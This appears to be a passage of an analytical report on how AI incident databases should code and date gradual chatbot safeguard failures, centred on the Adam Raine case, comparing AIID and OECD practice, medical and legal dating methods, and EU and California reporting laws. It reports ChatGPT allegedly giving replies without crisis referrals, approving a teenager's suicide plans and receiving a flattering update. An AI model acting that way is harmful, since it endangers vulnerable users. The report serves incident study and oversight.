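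A coded sequence of events would record the details of a gradual failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, as aviation investigators do. It divides the causes into three groups: system factors, which come from training and design; contextual factors, which come from the situation and the inputs; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The framework is for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, but much of it would apply to a chatbot. Safety training would be a system factor, the user's messages and stored memories would be contextual factors, and taking a real plan for fiction would be a cognitive error.

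For the Raine case, the sequence would record a missing crisis response in December, some safe replies in March, sometimes within hours or minutes of an unsafe one, and unsafe replies in April. It would show that the safeguard was erratic, which neither a category nor a yes/no field would show. Coders could also correct one entry without reclassifying the whole incident.

This method takes far more work than AIID's usual short record. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and access to the system, but they point out that public databases seldom contain such material. Without the logs, a coder would be arranging excerpts from a complaint, and a list of dated entries could make a selective account look complete. The method makes sense for the few cases with long, dated transcripts.

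Creating separate records is the least useful way to document erosion. AIID lets an editor keep one record for a long episode and another for an event within it, if that event has a date, consequence or response worth finding by itself. Each suicide attempt alleged in the Raine case might qualify. But AIID's incidents require harm or near harm, so the exchanges in which ChatGPT responded safely would get no record. Readers then could not tell from the database whether the safeguard had ever worked.

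Splitting episodes would also inflate the counts, which already contain many duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles about chatbot risks, three individual cases remained.

The yes/no/unknown field is the best first step because coders can add it to every chatbot incident without changing anything else. Recording a sequence of events is worth the extra effort when a long transcript is public.

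### How much evidence a coder needs

To code erosion as "yes", a coder needs an early exchange in which a safeguard worked and a later one in which the same safeguard failed on a comparable request. Both requests should be of the same kind, such as a plain statement of intent or a question about methods, and about equally explicit. If the user disguised only the second request, the two aren't comparable. The order of the exchanges must be clear, but exact dates aren't necessary.

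A success followed by a later failure is easy to find even when a safeguard has not worsened. Suppose a safeguard fails at random on half of all comparable requests, and this rate never changes. If a user makes ten such requests, a lawyer has a 99% chance of finding at least one success that came before a later failure.

The other exchanges help to rule this out. If all ten results are available and the safeguard worked every time up to some point and failed every time after it, chance is a poor explanation, because a randomly failing safeguard would produce that pattern less than 1% of the time. With three results, it would do so 25% of the time. An unreliable safeguard can produce a mixture of early failures and late successes even if it isn't eroding, so that mixture should not count as "yes" unless there are enough results to show that failures became more common.

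| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Yes | The safeguard worked, then failed on a comparable request, and the other known exchanges fit that order |
| No | The safeguard failed from the first comparable request onwards, or a full log shows a steady failure rate |
| Unknown | A coder checked, but the evidence is missing, mixed or open to another explanation |
| Blank | Nobody has checked |

Coders could borrow the labels "known" and "potential" from the GMF to show how strong the evidence for a "yes" is. Quoted excerpts would justify "potential". "Known" should require either a full log in which failures become more common as the conversation continues, or reruns showing that the failure depended on the earlier conversation.

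A code of "no" also needs evidence. If a news report quotes one harmful reply and mentions no earlier conversation, the code should be "unknown", because the reporter may have left out the safe replies or never seen them. The code should also be "unknown" if the developer changed the model between the two exchanges and nobody can test the old version. If reruns show that the change in the model explains the failure, the code should be "no".

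By these rules, most of the current lawsuits would be classed as "unknown", because their public accounts don't include a specific early exchange in which a safeguard worked. Allan Brooks used a chatbot for work tasks for years without trouble, but that doesn't count as an early success because those tasks hardly tested a safeguard.

The Raine case is still classified as "unknown", despite far more evidence. Too few exchanges are public to show whether failures became more common. ChatGPT's safer replies in March and its alleged approval of Raine's plans in April could form a qualifying pair, but the family also alleges unsafe replies as early as January, and some safe replies came after unsafe ones.

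A coder should be able to change an answer of "unknown" later. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents asks for the likely cause in the first report and allows the definitive cause to be given in the final one. If the court unseals the remaining Raine transcripts, coders could list every comparable request in order and replace "unknown" with a better-supported answer.

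## How to date a failure that built up over months

A coder who can't tell whether a safeguard eroded still has to give the incident a date. The failure, the harm and the first news report usually fall within a day or two of each other in a car crash, but they can be months apart in a chatbot case. Most databases have a field for only one date.

AIID's editors knew of this problem before the chatbot lawsuits. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues listed "temporal ambiguities" among the main difficulties of their work. It can be unclear how long an incident lasted or when harm occurred, and some incidents consist of events that are hard to separate. One of their examples was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families were wrongly accused of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A natural starting date would be when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use, but that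 date is unclear. The end date is also unclear, because many of the families' children went into foster care.

### AIID's rules and the date of Incident 1192

In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor give editors six dates to try, in order of preference. All six can be worked out, at least roughly, for Adam Raine's death:

| Order | Date to use | Incident 1192 |
|---|---|---|
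| 1 | The harmful event | April 11, 2025, the day he died |
| 2 | The first harm in an ongoing episode | March 22, 2025, the first alleged suicide attempt |
| 3 | The earliest event in a connected series | January 2025, or December 2024 |
| 4 | A lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation | August 26, 2025 |
| 5 | The first public report of harm | August 26, 2025 |
| 6 | Publication of the main source | Late August 2025 |

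AIID uses the date of his death. The lawsuit came 137 days later, and AIID added the incident to its database the same day.

The guide's first two rules can both seem to apply to Adam Raine's case. The example for the first rule is a vehicle striking an object, which his death resembles because it happened on one day. The example for the second is the earliest documented decision by a discriminatory system, and his months of conversation resemble a series of such decisions. The editor's choice of rule therefore depends on whether the incident is the death or the whole episode that led to it.

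The second rule is also hard to apply because AIID counts psychological harm. If the conversations themselves harmed him, the first harm came before March 22, perhaps in January or earlier, and nobody could date it exactly from the public record.

Neither side disputes the date of death, and an editor can establish it without a transcript or a theory about what ChatGPT did. But it marks the end of the episode, when any failure of the safeguards was well advanced.

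It also makes fatal and non-fatal cases hard to compare. Suppose the same safeguard starts to fail two users in the same week of January. One dies in April, and the other recovers from a psychosis that began in January. An editor would probably date the first case to April under the first rule and the second to January under the second rule. A chart would then show the cases three months apart, even though the safeguard started to fail both users in the same week.

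Atherton and McGregor let editors depart from the rules where following them would make a record less accurate, and ask for a short note if the departure affects the date. Incident 1192 follows the first rule but has such a note anyway. Readers can reconstruct much of the chronology from the timeline the AI Incident Database added to the incident's page, but researchers who sort incidents by date can't, because the note is ordinary text and the sortable field holds only April 11.

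### Three OECD entries for one death

AIID treats a later lawsuit or a regulator's response as a new report on the same incident. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on Adam Raine's death, dated August 2025, November 2025 and April 2026, not counting the entry that seems to combine his death with the Soelberg case.

The August entry is based on coverage of the lawsuit. The November entry, OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), is based on coverage of OpenAI's defence in court. Its title suggests a new suit, although the family had sued three months earlier. The third entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), covers the campaign for legislation by the teenager's mother, and its summary doesn't include the date of death.

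The repetition follows from how the monitor works. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to cover the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the group's articles from highly ranked outlets.

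The monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". To catch duplicates, a model compares each new entry with the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and can group them. It did not group these three entries.

The November entry shows how the grouping can go wrong. One of its articles is about retailers' holiday advertising. The AI-written note on another article correctly describes OpenAI's defence as a response to "a prior AI Incident". But the monitor gives the whole entry the most common classification among its articles, and most of the notes classify the coverage as an incident, so the entry is labelled an incident.

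The OECD's methodology includes no rule for setting an entry's date. The three dates for this case follow bursts of news coverage, so they are useful for studying when the public heard about it, but they don't show when ChatGPT's safeguards failed. Someone who counted each entry as a separate death would count this death twice in 2025 and once in 2026.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposed standard form for reporting AI incidents. Seven of the form's 29 items are mandatory. Its only date, the "date of first known occurrence", is optional, and the framework does not specify whether the "occurrence" is the first harm or the first failure. For Incident 1192, the date could be March 22, 2025 or the date of a reply in December 2024.

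### What the choice of date changes

The choice of date affects yearly counts. Incident 1192 belongs to 2025 if it is dated by the death, but to 2024 if it is dated by the first reply that appears, from the family's account, to have been a failure. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024 after about ten months of using Character.AI, so dating his case by the start of his use would put it in 2023. The databases record only a few such deaths a year, so moving one or two to an adjacent year can turn a rise into a fall.

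The date also affects which model appears responsible. Researchers who don't know the model version may infer it from the incident date, and for Adam Raine's death the answer depends on the date they use:

| Date used | OpenAI's default model | February 2025 revision of its rules | Flattering update of late April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known failure, December 2024 | GPT-4o | Still to come | Still to come |
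| Death, April 11, 2025 | GPT-4o | In force | Still to come |
| Lawsuit, August 26, 2025 | GPT-5 | In force | Already withdrawn |

Only the third row has the wrong model, since Adam Raine never used GPT-5. The first two rows have the right model but support different explanations. Using the date of death could lead an analyst to conclude that the February revision caused the failure, but the December reply shows that the problem had started before that revision.

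Dating an incident by the lawsuit instead of the death can make a fix look useless. OpenAI announced its break reminders in early August 2025, almost four months after the death but before the lawsuit. Using the lawsuit date makes it look as if the reminders were already in place and failed to prevent the incident.

Even an exact date of death may not show whether a fix worked. Austin Gordon died in the autumn of 2025, possibly after OpenAI's October 3 update, and the safeguards may have begun to fail before it. If both are true, his case would show that the update did not reverse an existing problem, but not whether a user who started after the update faced the same danger.

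Dating failures by lawsuit also creates clusters that reflect when lawyers were ready to file. Plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, but one concerns the death of Zane Shamblin, which AIID dates to July. A reader who counted the suits by filing date might wrongly blame the cluster on the October 3 update.

Media attention can have a similar effect. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, groups reports from the monitor into 14 themes, including child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share could rise because harm became more common, because a trial brought old cases back into the news, or because other themes received less attention. The paper's measure is suitable for tracking attention but not failures.

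Dating by harm avoids these surges but undercounts recent harm, which usually isn't public yet. If every death took 137 days to become public, a chart drawn on December 31 would show none after August 16. The delay alone would account for the apparent improvement in the last four and a half months of the year.

### Keeping onset, report and discovery apart

Medicine and law have dealt with slow harm for much longer than AI incident databases have existed. A report of a suspected drug reaction has separate fields for when the patient started taking the drug, when the reaction began and when the company first received the report. A reporter who knows only the month or year can enter just that.

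The time from a patient's first dose of a drug to a reaction helps show whether the drug is a plausible cause and how long doctors should watch new patients. The time from reaction to report measures how slowly information arrives. For chatbots, the corresponding intervals would be from first use to first failure, and from harm to report. In the Raine case, the time from harm to report is 137 days if the harm is the death, or 157 days if it is the first alleged attempt.

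Drug safety researchers expect reports to surge after a warning or a prominent lawsuit, because publicity prompts people to report old reactions. If researchers know both when each reaction began and when it was reported, they can distinguish a surge in reports from a surge in reactions. If the reactions began over several years but were reported in the same month, the drug probably didn't become more dangerous that month.

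With both dates for many past cases, researchers can estimate how many recent ones are still missing. The simplest method divides the number of known cases by the share that normally becomes public within the same time:

estimated total = known cases ÷ share usually reported by now

If half of past deaths became public within four months, three known deaths from four months ago suggest a true total of about six. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It also assumes that lawyers and journalists find new cases as quickly as they found old ones, which is doubtful after a year of heavy publicity.

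The law also uses the date of discovery. In many US states, the time limit for suing over a hidden injury starts when the injured person knew, or should have known, about the injury and its likely cause. Courts developed such rules for cases such as a surgical instrument left inside a patient, where the time limit could otherwise run out before anyone knew of the mistake. The rule changes when the time limit starts but not the date of the injury.

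Chatbot failures are often hidden at first. Adam Raine's parents learned about his chatbot conversations only when they searched his devices after his death. A user with delusions may discover the failure even later, because he can't recognize it until he stops believing what the chatbot told him. If a database records when the family or user found out, researchers can separate the delay in noticing the failure from the delay in making it public.

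These fields offer principles but no ready-made reporting form for chatbots. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries on how to design reporting institutions, but it leaves out operational details such as which dates to collect.

### When the onset is known only as a range

The onset, when a safeguard first began to fail, is usually the hardest date to establish. Statisticians have the same problem with infections. If a patient's HIV test was negative in March and positive in September, the infection became detectable sometime between the two tests. Statisticians call this interval censoring, because they know only the interval that contains the true date.

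For a safeguard, a correct response takes the place of the negative test and a failure takes the place of the positive one. Suppose an invented user plainly states an intention to die four times, in equally explicit terms:

| Date | Total turns so far | Did the chatbot give a crisis response? |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 40 | Yes |
| March 10 | 180 | Yes |
| March 24 | 610 | No |
| April 2 | 900 | No |

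The failure began after March 10 and no later than March 24, or between turns 180 and 610. A coder who had to enter one date might choose the midpoint, March 17. But there is no evidence that the safeguard changed that day, and a later researcher could easily mistake the guess for an observation.

Suppose the developer updated the model on March 17. The interval includes that date, so the failure could have begun before or after the update. More of the log could settle the order. Another correct response on March 20 would narrow the interval to March 20–24, and the update would remain a possible cause. A failure on March 15 would narrow it to March 10–15, too early for the update to have started the problem.

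Coders should record the range in turns as well as in dates. Dates are needed to compare the range with updates, but erosion depends on the conversation. One user may take a year to reach turn 610 and another a weekend, so dates alone would make their cases look very different.

The same approach works across many cases. Let F(t) be the probability that a safeguard has begun to fail by turn t. The cases provide three kinds of information:

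- If the last success came at turn L and the first failure at turn R, the probability of that result is F(R) − F(L).
- If the first comparable request already failed, at turn R, the probability is F(R).
- If every known response was correct, the last of them at turn L, the probability is 1 − F(L).

Researchers can then find the curve F that makes the whole set of cases most likely, without guessing an exact turn for any of them. But they need cases of the third kind, in which the safeguard had not failed when the observations stopped. Lawsuits almost never include these, so a curve based only on lawsuits would make safeguards seem to fail much sooner and more often than they do.

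The method also assumes that once a safeguard starts failing, it keeps failing. But chatbots often recover, and one that fails at random can produce a run of successes followed by a run of failures by chance. The four results in the example therefore narrow down the date of a lasting failure only if there was one, and establishing that requires separate evidence.

A coder can't construct a proper interval for Incident 1192 because the chatbot's reply to the first quoted disclosure, in December 2024, was already a failure, and no earlier success on a comparable message is public. If the safeguard once worked for such messages, it began to fail sometime between September, when the user started using the chatbot regularly, and that December reply. If it never covered them, the failure has no onset to date.

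### A record with seven dates

A database could keep its single incident date for sorting and add seven others. For Incident 1192, they would be:

| Entry | Date | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| First use | September 2024 | Start of regular use, according to the family |
| First crisis disclosure | December 2024 | First quoted message about suicide; AIID's note starts the conversations in January |
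| Last known safeguard success | March 27, 2025 | Warning that his life could be in danger; OpenAI's count of referrals has no public dates |
| First known failure | December 2024 | Reply without a crisis referral, as quoted by the family |
| Harm | March 22 and April 11, 2025 | First alleged attempt; death |
| Discovery | Between April 11 and August 26, 2025 | His parents found the conversations after his death and before they sued |
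| Report | August 26, 2025 | Lawsuit |

The last known success comes more than three months after the first known failure, whereas in a steady decline it would come before. A coder therefore shouldn't calculate an onset automatically from these two entries. The onset interval should start at the last success on a comparable request *before* the first failure. If no such success is known, the start should stay blank.

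Each entry also needs its source, its precision and a label such as "alleged". Otherwise a month taken from one side's complaint would look as reliable as a date of death. Where possible, the coder should add the model version in use on that date. Perset and colleagues include a field for the system's name and version, but it is optional and applies to the whole incident, so it is inadequate for a conversation that continued through several updates.

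The main objection to recording each date in its own field is the extra work. But in this case, AIID's editor had already found five of the seven dates and put them in the note: first use, first disclosure, harm, report and, indirectly, the latest possible date of discovery. Moving them into separate fields would take little time. The dates of the last success and first failure take more work to find, because someone has to read the transcripts or the complaint. Those two fields would have to stay blank in most records, but researchers could still use the other dates.

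Recording separate dates lets researchers use the one that suits their question. The date of harm is best for counting deaths, and the report date is best for studying publicity and delay. The interval in which the failure began, if known, is best for judging a model update or a fix. The single incident date should remain the date of harm, because it is usually the easiest to verify and changes least as a lawsuit develops.

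### What starts the clock under reporting laws

Developers hold the logs that could fill the blank entries, so legally requiring them to report incidents could help. The EU and California have passed relevant laws, but their deadlines start from different events.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. In the version published as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days, and a suspected link is enough to require a report. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can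 send an incomplete report and complete it later.

These deadlines probably don't bind any chatbot company yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for those on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for those covered by existing product laws. The European Commission drafted guidance and a reporting template when it still expected the rules to apply from August 2026. A general chatbot used for homework or companionship also doesn't clearly fall into either group. If one did, and the same company made both the model and the chatbot, the report would usually go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

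Article 55 of the Act is more relevant to ChatGPT. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but it doesn't specify a number of days.

California's main law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This could include ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, because the exception for work tools applies only to bots used solely for work. From July 1, 2027, operators must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, so the due date doesn't depend on when an incident began.

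The report must give the number of crisis referrals that the operator issued in the previous calendar year, along with its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. That number counts the times the safeguard worked. If it fell from 90,000 to 60,000, perhaps fewer users were in crisis or the chatbot missed more of them. To tell which, the state would need the number of times users disclosed suicidal thoughts, ideally grouped by how far into the conversation each disclosure came. Operators can't add this because the law limits the report to the listed items.

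The same law has one requirement that depends on the length of a conversation. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default suggest a break at least every three hours during continuing use. These reminders might shorten some sessions, but they create no record of what happened in them.

In September 2026, California's governor signed a second law, named after Adam Raine. It sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. No alert is due if the chatbot treats a teenager's message as harmless, so the duty depends on a safeguard that may itself have failed. An alert wouldn't by itself add anything to a public database, but it could make the date of discovery months earlier.

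Under the EU rules, the reporting deadline would run from the date the company became aware of the incident, which is open to argument when the failure was gradual. OpenAI knew of Adam Raine's death by August 26, 2025 at the latest. If the 10-day limit had applied from then, a report would have been due by September 5, 147 days after he died. But he had allegedly told ChatGPT on March 22 about a suicide attempt. If a regulator treated that message as making the company aware of serious harm, the 15-day limit would have expired on April 6, five days before his death.

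A company could reasonably dispute that reading, because no employee may have seen the message. Its argument is weaker if its own software flagged the message, as the family says happened with 377 of his messages, and weaker still if a human reviewer read it. To be useful to regulators, an incident record would therefore need an eighth date, the day the developer learned of the harm, with a note of whether a person or only software detected it.
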